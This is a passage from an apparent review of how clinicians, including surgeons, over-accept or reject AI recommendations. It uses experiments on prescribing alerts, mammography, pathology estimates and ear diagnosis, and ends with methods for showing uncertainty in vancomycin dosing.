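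The last column comes from a later analysis of what the students opened, by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. It covers only cases in which a student opened the reference at least once, which happened about 65% of the time. Eleven students never opened it, and 34 opened it for every patient. (This analysis leaves out three of the nine patients, because the researchers had interrupted students while they were reading about those patients' medicines.)

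When the software failed, significantly fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine than when they had no software. Those who did not look it up were more likely to prescribe it. Similarly, when the software raised a false alarm, students who did not look up the medicine named in the alert were more likely to drop it.

The evidence that the software reduced checking is stronger than the evidence that reduced checking caused the errors. Every student worked both with and without the software, with patients randomly assigned to each condition, so the software very probably caused the drop in checking. But the students chose whether to look something up, and those who did may also have been more careful or known more pharmacology. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera consider it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. That seems reasonable, but proving it would require an experiment that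 controls who looks things up.

When the software failed, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine even though they had opened the entry that described the problem, compared with 35% of those without software. Researchers on human error call this "looking but not seeing". A physician could do the same with the man whose record says 100 kg. She might open last month's clinic letter, which gives his weight as 80 kg, and be logged by the hospital's computer as having checked, but still confirm 50 units because she wasn't expecting to find anything wrong.

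Overwork does not explain these results well. Students were no more prone to automation bias when they had eight medicines to prescribe instead of three, or when the researchers interrupted them with another task. A separate analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors had experienced less mental strain than those who caught them, perhaps because they put in less effort when the software seemed to be doing the work. But the experiment was a weak test of workload. Longer lists barely raised the error rate even without software, and after an interruption the half-finished order was still on the screen. A night shift with several deteriorating patients could have quite different effects.

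The experiment also can't separate the effects of the software's two failures, a missing alert and a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have thought she had found the only problem on the list and stopped looking. If so, the false alert contributed to the mistakes attributed to the missing one.

Students missed 55 wrong doses without software, 9 with working software and 72 with failing software. The failing-software figure covers more cases (356, compared with 324), and at the no-software rate students would have missed about 60. Failing software therefore seems to have added only a modest number of missed wrong doses, whereas missed wrong drugs doubled from 57 to 116. Nobody tested this difference, and the students may already have been missing most of the wrong doses unaided. They were also beginners, and the software commented on orders instead of proposing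 doses.

### Trust built by earlier correct advice

If a program's last 200 recommendations were sound, checking the next one seems like a waste of time, and usually it is. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier automation research in which people became worse at noticing failures as the system became more reliable. More accurate software would make fewer errors, but clinicians might catch a smaller share of them.

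A well-known early medical experiment on this tested diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

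Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

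The experiment shows that the radiologists did far worse when the program's advice was wrong, but not how much of this came from trust. Because all of them saw ten correct suggestions at the start, which gave them a reason to trust the program, we can't tell whether they would have been harder to mislead without those ten. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to grade than the others.

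A later pilot study from the University of Nottingham deals with the second problem. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers judged mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final set had 60 cases. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Wrong marks on healthy breasts did not mislead the readers, who correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it.

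This differs from the earlier result, in which inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high. One possible explanation is that readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but they have nothing to inspect when there is no mark. Another is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, which would produce both changes even if they placed no special trust in the tool.

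Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on the cancers the tool had missed 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone, and that each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers regard this as a sign of automation bias, but the differences seem too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. Most of these misses probably came from how readers judged what they saw, as with the students who opened the right page and still missed the danger.

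In another recent experiment, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then learned whether it was correct. The first four were correct and the fifth was wrong. Only 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth, compared with an acceptance rate of 50% for wrong recommendations overall.

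In one of the two sets of cases, participants' average trust rating rose from 5.04 to 5.38 out of 7 over the four correct recommendations, then dropped to 3.56 at the fifth, before anyone had told them it was wrong. So a short run of good advice did not make people accept whatever came next. But four cases are hardly comparable with months on a ward, and the fifth recommendation may just have looked implausible. Participants who gave one recommendation a high rating also tended to rate the next one higher, which could reflect growing trust or simply that some people give higher ratings than others.

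### Anchoring and time pressure

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. A recommended dose could easily act as an anchor, and the closest test so far comes from a pathology task whose answer was also a number.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests on a tumour work only if the sample contains enough tumour cells. The experts first made their estimates without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI was a real program that was highly accurate on about half the images and far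 off on many of the others.

With the AI's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues then modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, so the AI counted for nearly as much as the experts' own judgement. The experts still shifted toward the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, though less strongly.

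A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, since someone who has two independent estimates of similar quality should roughly average them, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. As in the radiotherapy study by Niraula and colleagues, the weight may also overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who corrected a careless first estimate could appear to have moved toward the AI even if she had ignored it.

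The time limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. A related measure of reliance showed a statistically significant rise, from 0.48 to 0.54. If the same shift applied to insulin, a physician who prefers 40 units and sees a recommendation of 80 would sign for about 3 units more when rushed. This is noticeable but small compared with the roughly 16 units the recommendation would have added without the time limit.

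#### What the 7% figure counts

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%. They counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that share. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert who had been correct when working alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed the AI to the correct side. Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, although the average error fell.

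The 7% figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 estimates include those for images on which the AI was right, where this kind of error could not occur. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the 25% cut-off for a quarter of the estimates, the rate among those 140 would be 27%. The cut-off also distorts the count. A shift from 24% to 26% can count as automation bias, but a shift from 30% to 90% can't, because both estimates are above the cut-off. Doses have no single cut-off of this kind, and an error like the second would usually be far more dangerous.

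Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the limit. It did seem to make them worse, as the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report these figures only descriptively because there were so few cases.

Other experiments add little evidence that time pressure leads clinicians to accept wrong advice. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the half of participants who had 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and the half with no time limit accepted 49.5%. The two groups saw different cases, so time pressure could still have had an effect.

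### Outcomes that seem to confirm the advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, shows how clinicians who accept a wrong recommendation can fail to learn from what happens to the patient. In its experiments, described in the previous section, an AI wrongly labelled patients as highly or barely sensitive to a drug, and physicians treated those labelled highly sensitive more often. The physicians chose only whether to give the drug, not how much.

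In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictional patients, 30 with each label, and learned right after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Under both labels, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The labels were therefore meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this by comparing recovery rates. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct answer for both was 50.

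A physician who followed the labels to this extent treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw roughly 19 recover. She treated about 17 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients and saw roughly 12 recover. The recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both groups, but she saw more recoveries in the first. If she remembers successes and doesn't work out rates, her experience seems to confirm the labels. The data partly fit this account, because physicians who gave the drug to more of the "barely sensitive" patients also judged it more effective in them.

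The second experiment used a drug that had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0 for both. Because they treated most of the first group, they had few untreated patients in it for comparison.

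AI's role in this is less clear, because an earlier version of the study, with members of the public and labels that did not come from an AI, produced the same pattern. Vinas, Blanco and Matute also suggest that deferring to the labels may have been sensible at the start. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no knowledge to set against the labels, and nobody told them that the system was untested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which asked the physicians about results they had just seen.

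Insulin dosing gives faster feedback than most treatments because the next glucose reading arrives within hours, but the physician sees only the result of the dose she signed for. If the man who weighs 80 kg gets 50 units and his glucose falls to a low but safe level, she may conclude that the recommendation was good without knowing what 40 units would have done. A moderately wrong dose will often produce an acceptable reading, and each such reading can strengthen her trust in the software.

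Even explicit correction may not reduce trust in an AI's recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and awarded or deducted ten points for each decision. Trust did not decline over the 21 cases in one of the two sets, even though more than half the recommendations were wrong.

### Fluent advice from language models

Language models give well-written explanations for their recommendations, and a clinician may take good writing as a sign that the medical advice is sound. In the antibiotic example from Hambrick and colleagues, Claude went through suitable equations but then recommended less than half the right dose.

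A randomised trial of 44 physicians tested whether wrong advice from a language model makes doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Accuracy was 73.3% among those who received wrong advice and 84.9% in the other group. The physicians had all been trained in the use of AI, so knowing that these models make mistakes did not fully protect them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) counts the trial among the evidence that reliance on AI can harm diagnosis. He also warns that this evidence comes from single or otherwise limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

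Wrong advice did damage in the trial, but the trial can't establish that fluency was the reason. Testing that would require giving two groups of physicians the same wrong recommendation, with one group seeing a bare answer and the other a confident, well-organised paragraph. Students in the prescribing experiment dropped safe medicines in 64.3% of cases after an alert that gave a generic warning followed by specific details, so over-acceptance does not depend on a language model's prose. It is unknown whether such prose makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong doses.

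### Accepting advice that one distrusts

The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues suggests that clinicians' stated trust doesn't show whether they are about to accept a bad recommendation. The 68 participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680).

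The figures depend slightly on how one counts missing answers. Participants with the 45-second limit recorded no decision in 50 cases, which Choudhury and colleagues counted as rejections. Excluding these cases, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

The average rating can be lower because participants recognized some of the wrong recommendations as wrong and found the rest convincing, so these averages do not show that people accepted advice they knew to be bad. A participant who rated a recommendation 4 out of 7 also had to accept or reject it, and may have accepted it because she had no better answer of her own. On a ward she could look something up, ask a colleague or change part of the plan. Participants in the experiment could do none of these, and they were not asked for their own diagnosis first.

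The sample also limits how far the result applies to prescribers. Nearly nine in ten participants were nurses, whom the researchers recruited through an online panel without checking their licences. They had to judge diagnoses, which is not most nurses' usual work. The software was also wrong in 11 of its 21 recommendations, making it much less reliable than anything a hospital would knowingly use. Participants accepted half the wrong advice, which is a reason to measure behaviour separately from trust, but it is a poor estimate of how often clinicians would accept wrong dose recommendations.

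Attitudes to AI did not predict behaviour either in the experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, who suggest that people may hold automatic attitudes toward technology that a questionnaire does not detect. Confidence may be a more useful warning sign, since the pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues relied on the AI more when they felt more confident in the estimates they made with its help.

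### Why other studies find that clinicians ignore AI

Not all the evidence points to over-acceptance. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with that of Küper and colleagues (2025), who studied 223 dermatologists classifying skin images. The dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but they mostly kept to their own judgement.

Other studies have found that clinicians reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Sometimes they changed a correct answer to a wrong one although the AI had been right, and experienced examiners did this more often.

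Access to a very good model can also make almost no difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. Physicians in this trial could consult the model, whereas participants in most of the other experiments saw a recommendation already made. Some of the gap between the physicians' scores and the model's may therefore come from how they used it rather than from rejecting its output.

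Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. A hypothetical physician sees 100 wrong recommendations. In 60 cases she has no firm view, or has made the same mistake herself, and she accepts the recommendation. In the other 40 she has already reached a better answer, but she abandons it in 10. She could accurately be described as severely over-accepting, because she accepted 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, or as stubbornly independent, because she gave up her own answer in only a quarter of the cases in which she disagreed.

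The experiments differ in whether participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in the nurse-dominant study never recorded one, and the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw the AI's label before deciding. The pathologists had given their own estimate weeks earlier, and they seldom followed the AI across the 25% line in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. A clinician who sees the software's answer before forming a view has no earlier judgment to defend and may have only that answer to go on.

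Expertise also affects whether clinicians accept wrong advice. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, while most of the nurses were judging diagnoses outside their usual role. In mammography, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and pathologists with more years in practice gave the AI's estimate less weight. In the endoscopy study, however, experienced examiners also rejected advice that would have helped them. Greater caution alone leads clinicians to accept less wrong advice but reject more good advice. To reduce both errors, they must be able to tell good advice from bad, which requires the information to check it and the knowledge to interpret that information.

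Specialists may have less of an advantage in judging doses. An experienced radiologist can often see that a suggestion is wrong. An intensive care consultant can spot an extreme dose, as doctors usually did in Festor's simulation, but often can't know the right vasopressor rate until the patient responds. That might be why years of experience made so little difference to how closely doctors followed the AI's doses in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment.

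## What is known about surgeons

No published experiment seems to have tested whether surgeons accept wrong dose recommendations from AI. The participants in the dosing experiments were intensive care doctors, radiation oncologists and other physicians. Studies of surgeons and AI have mostly used other tasks, such as diagnosing ear disease from photographs, outlining anatomy on a video image or judging a language model's written advice. How far these results apply to dosing depends partly on which doses surgeons decide.

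### Who decides which dose

The division differs between countries and hospitals, but this is a common arrangement:

| Dose | Who usually decides | Who else could notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners before and after the operation | Surgical team, with a physician's advice in difficult cases | Ward pharmacist, nurse |
| Preventive antibiotic | Surgeon, usually following a hospital protocol | Anaesthetist, who often gives it |
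| Opioids to take home | Junior member of the surgical team | Dispensing pharmacist |
| Local anaesthetic injected into the wound | Surgeon | Anaesthetist, scrub nurse |
| Anaesthetic drugs, fluid and vasopressors during the operation | Anaesthetist | Surgeon, but only from their effects |
| Fluid and vasopressors in intensive care | Intensive care doctor | Nurse, pharmacist |
| Vancomycin adjusted to blood levels | Pharmacist or physician | Nurse, surgical team |

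Most of the research on AI dosing concerns drugs that surgeons don't usually control. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an intensive care simulation in which one patient had sepsis from a perforated gut and another had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue. Surgeons normally operate on both conditions, but the nurse asked an intensive care doctor for the fluid and vasopressor doses. Insulin is a partial exception, because a junior surgeon signs for it on some surgical wards and a diabetes team does on others.

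When several people share decisions about a patient's treatment, the person approving a dose may not know the fact that would reveal an error. For example, a surgeon knows how hard it was to stop the bleeding during an operation, which matters for the next dose of blood thinner. The pharmacist can see the order and the kidney tests but may not know about the bleeding. If software recommends a dose from the record alone, the pharmacist could check every recorded number and still approve a dose that the surgeon would have questioned.

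Local anaesthetic has a similar problem. Suppose the man who weighs 80 kg but is recorded as 100 kg needs a hernia repair. The surgeon plans to use bupivacaine, a long-acting local anaesthetic, which the software limits to 2 mg per kilogram (a simplified figure). The software calculates a limit of 200 mg, but the man's real limit is 160 mg. If the anaesthetist has already injected 100 mg to numb a nerve, only 60 mg of that remains. The anaesthetist knows about the first injection and the surgeon controls the second, so neither knows the total unless they talk.

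Surgeons may also learn little from the outcomes of wrong doses. If a preventive antibiotic dose is too low, any infection will appear days later, and most patients won't get one anyway. If an opioid prescription is too large, any harm will happen after the patient has gone home.

### A blood thinner and a chatbot

Ha and Kelley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a real case that shows how this can go wrong, although the AI did not recommend a dose. A 69-year-old man with a broken hip and blood clots in both legs bled heavily into his thigh while on a full dose of heparin and needed urgent surgery. Two days later he started enoxaparin at the dose that prevents clots, which is lower than the dose that treats them.

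The orthopaedic team had to decide whether he also needed a filter in his main vein to stop clots reaching his lungs. They asked ChatGPT four general questions, including how likely such a clot was in a patient already on a blood thinner. They did not say he was on the preventive dose. ChatGPT cited low risks from studies that, according to Ha and Kelley, involved patients on full treatment. The team concluded that he should continue his current treatment without a filter.

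The internal medicine consultants, who were already following the patient, pointed out that he was not on a treatment dose. His blood count then stabilised, and he tolerated the full treatment dose without complications. The consultants did not recommend a filter at that point either, but for different reasons. Ha and Kelley believe that without the consultants' intervention he might have stayed on the preventive dose, with a higher risk of clots.

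The orthopaedic surgeons could have caught this error themselves, because the dose was in the patient's record. The consultants had an advantage because they were seeing him to manage his blood thinners. The surgeons had also put their questions and ChatGPT's answers in the notes, which probably made the omission easier to find. A single case can't show how often surgeons rely on chatbots this way. Ha and Kelley work in internal medicine, so they describe the case from the consultants' side.

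### When ear specialists disagree with the AI

The most detailed figures on disagreement come from ear, nose and throat, a surgical specialty. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors of otology (the ear branch of the specialty), five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 eardrum photographs. For the main diagnosis, the doctors chose between chronic middle ear disease with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later, they saw the photographs again with the AI's answers.

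The AI was right about 95 of the 100 photographs. In the cases where a clinician's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's, the results were as follows:

| Group | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (65.8%) | 48 of 50 (96.0%) | 11 of 26 (42.3%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84.0%) | 152 of 157 (96.8%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
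| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (79.7%) | 179 of 188 (95.2%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) |

Most of this acceptance was sensible. The professors' accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, the senior residents' from 65.0% to 93.8% and the junior residents' from 54.4% to 86.6%. The professors would have been even more accurate if they had copied the AI's answer every time.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of over-acceptance. The AI was wrong about five photographs, so the three professors had 15 chances to follow a wrong answer, and each group of residents had 25. After first disagreeing, the professors switched to the wrong answer twice (13% of their chances), the senior residents five times (20%) and the junior residents nine times (36%). The professors were misled less often than the residents, but the AI had been right in at least 13 of the 26 cases where they rejected its advice. With only five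 wrong answers and three professors, one unusual photograph could change these percentages a good deal.

Yi and colleagues suggest that the AI may sometimes have blurred the professors' judgement, because 15 of their correct diagnoses became wrong in the second round. But the AI had also given the correct diagnosis in at least 11 of those 15 cases, so it can't have misled the professors in those. People change their minds over three months, which may also explain some of the apparent acceptance of the AI's advice.

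The clinicians took a median of three seconds per photograph in both rounds, although they had a minute. That may be reasonable for recognising a familiar picture, but three seconds is too short for a surgeon to check whether a recommended dose was calculated from the patient's correct weight.

### Novices and experts in pituitary surgery

Surgeons reach the pituitary gland through the nose and open the sella, the bony hollow that holds it. The carotid arteries run on either side, so opening the bone in the wrong place can be disastrous. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to outline the sella on six still images, then showed them the AI's outlines and let them revise their own. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline that surgeons had agreed on,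 with 100% being a perfect match.

| Group (six people each) | Score alone | Score with AI | Outlines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 25 of 36 |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 25 of 36 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 12 of 36 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 14 of 36 |

An outline resembles a dose more than a diagnosis does, because a surgeon can move it part of the way toward the AI's outline. The students changed their outlines more often than the experts did, and their scores improved far more. With the AI, all three less experienced groups scored higher than the experts.

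The experts seem to have been more reluctant than the students to change their outlines, with no sign that they were better at choosing when to do so. The experts' scores rose on 13 images and fell on 6, while the students' rose on 24 and fell on 8. When a score changed, it therefore fell in about a third of cases for experts and a quarter for students. These proportions are approximate, partly because Khan and colleagues count more images with a changed score than with a changed outline. They also did not deliberately include any wrong outlines.

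*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though the results were inconsistent. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions about mammograms better than novices did, but seniority made little difference to how intensive care doctors responded to AI dose recommendations.

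Surgeons seem to notice when an outline is poor. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a 2026 preprint, reports an online experiment with clinicians experienced in this operation. Among those who saw the AI's outline without added information about its reliability, median trust was 5.00 out of 7 on the clip where the AI was most accurate and 3.67 on the clip where it was least accurate. However, lower trust doesn't guarantee that clinicians will reject the AI's output, as Choudhury and colleagues' experiment with nurses and physicians showed.

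*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of an early version of such a system on six patients. In the first operation, the software made a potentially dangerous error by marking part of the area over a carotid artery as sella, the safe place to enter. The patient was not harmed, and the team corrected the model before later operations. The operating surgeon had helped to develop the system and was looking for its mistakes, so a surgeon who had bought it as a finished product might have been less alert. Even so, the outline appeared over a live picture of the anatomy, and the surgeon could compare the two. A surgeon cannot check a dose this way, because nothing in the view of a hernia shows that 200 mg of local anaesthetic is too much.

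### Heart surgeons and a wrong number

*Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked five senior heart surgeons to judge written advice, which included numbers, from five language models, all now old, on 15 invented cases. The surgeons answered ten yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe. They then saw a reference answer by other surgeons and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable.

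The case with the most downgrades involved choosing the size of a ring to repair a leaking heart valve. Four of the five models recommended 30 to 32 mm, while the reference answer was 36 to 38 mm. As with a dose, software can give a convincing derivation for a wrong ring size. The models had set out their sizing method step by step, and the surgeons downgraded 27.2% of their ratings for this case after seeing the reference answer.

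Leon and colleagues call the downgrades over-acceptance. That may be right for the valve ring, but the surgeons were rating answers rather than choosing a treatment. Some may also have downgraded a reasonable response because it differed from the reference. The surgeons agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict in the first round and only slightly more in the second, which suggests that many of these questions had no clear answer.

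### What surgeons say about relying on AI

Surgeons are aware that AI could mislead them. Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed 20 theatre staff (22 according to the abstract), half of them surgeons, about software that marks safe and unsafe areas during gallbladder removal (*The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*). One surgeon worried about being "falsely reassured" and injuring a bile duct. Another thought a warning could be useful in a routine case, when a surgeon might be working almost on autopilot.

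*Assessing the Impact of AI and Digital Twins on Clinical Decision-Making* (Myshkina, Casabianca and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with only 18 respondents, half of them surgeons. Of those who answered the question about automation bias, 71% were concerned about it. These concerns are poor evidence of what surgeons would do with a wrong dose recommendation.

### What theatre conditions might change

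The effect of time pressure, hierarchy and divided attention on surgeons' acceptance of AI doses has to be inferred. These conditions probably raise acceptance when the dose is already filled in and the surgeon only has to confirm it. If surgeons have to open a separate program to get advice, the same conditions may stop them from consulting it at all.

Time pressure gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Time pressure could matter more in theatre, where checking takes more effort. A surgeon in sterile gloves can't open the record and has to ask someone else to read out the patient's weight. But many surgical doses are standard ones that the surgeon knows by heart, so a surgeon in a hurry may just order the usual amount. That would protect the patient from an odd recommendation but also lose the benefit of a good one.

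Hierarchy could weaken or strengthen the software's influence on juniors. If the consultant has named a dose, a junior will probably prescribe it whatever the software recommends. When the consultant is operating and the junior is writing discharge prescriptions alone, the software may be the only adviser available. In the interviews by Lia and colleagues, a surgeon said that "sometimes we hesitate to ask for help because it risks appearing inadequate". Junior intensive care doctors in Festor's simulation asked for senior help readily, but the researchers offered it every time and asking had no drawback. Telling juniors to trust their own judgement instead may not help, because the junior residents in the ear study were right in only one in six of the cases where they rejected the AI.

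Divided attention probably reduces checking, though the evidence is indirect. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial in which 19 neurosurgeons removed simulated tumours with and without AI outlines. Their technical scores improved from 17.3 to 19.8 with the AI, mainly because trainees did better, but they also rated their workload higher, at 26.4 compared with 22.3. In six real operations, observers recorded no significant distraction. The outlines were on a second screen and stayed off until someone pressed a pedal, so the surgical team could choose when to look. Surgeons often can't choose when a dose question comes. A nurse might read out a recommendation while the surgeon is trying to stop a bleed, and the surgeon might then accept 50 units as readily as 40.

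## What showing uncertainty or an explanation changes

A physician who sees only "50 units" can't tell whether the software had plenty of information about her patient or hardly any. Developers have proposed having the software show how uncertain its dose is or explain how it arrived at the dose. They hope she will then check doubtful recommendations more closely and accept sound ones. Experiments only partly support this, and most used tasks other than dosing.

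### What a single number hides

Vancomycin makes a good example because the arithmetic is short. In the earlier example, 2,000 mg a day divided by an estimated clearance of 4 litres an hour gave an exposure of 500 mg·h/L, in the middle of the target of 400 to 600. (Pharmacists usually call this exposure the AUC, for the area under the curve of drug level against time.)

Now suppose the patient's age, weight and kidney tests are compatible with any clearance between 3 and 5.5 litres an hour. At 3 litres, the same dose gives an exposure of about 667, which is above the target and could harm the kidneys. At 5.5 litres, it gives about 364, which may be too little to treat the infection. The dose meets the target only if the clearance is between about 3.3 and 5 litres an hour. If every clearance from 3 to 5.5 were equally likely (a simplification), the exposure would have about a 67% chance of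 being within the target, a 13% chance of being above it and a 20% chance of being below it.

No daily dose would keep the patient's exposure between 400 and 600 at both a clearance of 3 and a clearance of 5.5. He can have at most 1,800 mg if his clearance is 3, but needs at least 2,200 mg if it is 5.5. The physician would therefore do better to order a blood level than to guess at another dose. If the blood level narrowed the clearance to between 3.5 and 4.5, 2,000 mg would give an exposure between 444 and 571, and she could sign with some confidence. A screen that displayed only the dose would have shown 2,000 mg both before and after the test.

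She may not have to wait long for that information. According to *The Significance of Bayesian Pharmacokinetics in Dosing for Critically Ill Patients*, Bayesian programs need only one blood level, taken within 24 to 48 hours of starting treatment. The older calculation needs two, taken after the drug reaches steady state.

### Ways to state the uncertainty

A Bayesian program already works with a range of possible clearances, so it can display a range of exposures or the chance of meeting the target. Hospitals can also put the software where the signer will see it. *Implementation of Bayesian Software for Vancomycin Dosing* (Jantrakul, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes how Nebraska Medicine built such a program into its electronic record.

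The uncertainty can be large even when a program performs acceptably. *The Bayesian-Based Area under the Curve of Vancomycin* compared one program's predictions with measured trough levels (the lowest level, just before the next dose) and counted an average error of up to 20% as acceptable. An error in trough level is not the same as an error in exposure, but if the exposure were also off by 20%, a patient with a predicted exposure of 500 would be at 400 or 600, the edges of the target range. Some patients' errors would be larger than the average.

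Another approach is to run several models and see whether they agree. Researchers have published about 90 population models for vancomycin over two decades, according to a Japanese guideline, *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin*. They built them from different groups of patients, so the models can give different answers for the same person. If three of them estimated clearances of 3.2, 4 and 5 litres an hour, they would predict exposures of 625, 500 and 400 from the same 2,000 mg. The guideline also cites a comparison in which a model using only peak and trough samples estimated exposure 14% lower than one using many samples, for example 430 instead of 500.

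Machine-learning programs can do something similar. Developers may train several versions of a program and compare their answers, or run one program many times while randomly switching off some of its internal connections, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. Widely scattered answers suggest that the prediction is uncertain.

A conformal prediction interval is based on the program's past errors instead. The developers test the finished program on patients whose exposure they have measured but whose data they did not use in training. If about 90% of its predictions are within 110 mg·h/L of the measured value, the program can show each new prediction as a range of plus or minus 110, so 500 becomes 390 to 610. (The exact method includes a small correction for the number of test patients.) About 90% of these ranges should contain the true exposure if new patients resemble the test patients. But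 the 90% is an average across all patients, so the ranges could contain the true exposure for 97% of patients on ordinary wards and only 60% of those in intensive care.

Whatever the method, the stated uncertainty has to be calibrated, meaning that the program's probabilities match how often things happen. Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications*, a review of 56 studies, that large machine-learning models are often overconfident. Half of the studies concerned software that outlines tumours and organs on scans, and relatively few dealt with predicting dose. The median test set had 25 patients, too few to establish whether a 90% range contains the true value nine times out of ten.

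### Variation, ignorance and wrong inputs

The vancomycin range was wide because two people of the same age and weight, with the same kidney test results, can still clear the drug at different rates. More patients in the training data won't remove that difference, but measuring the drug level in this patient's blood will reduce the uncertainty about how fast he clears it.

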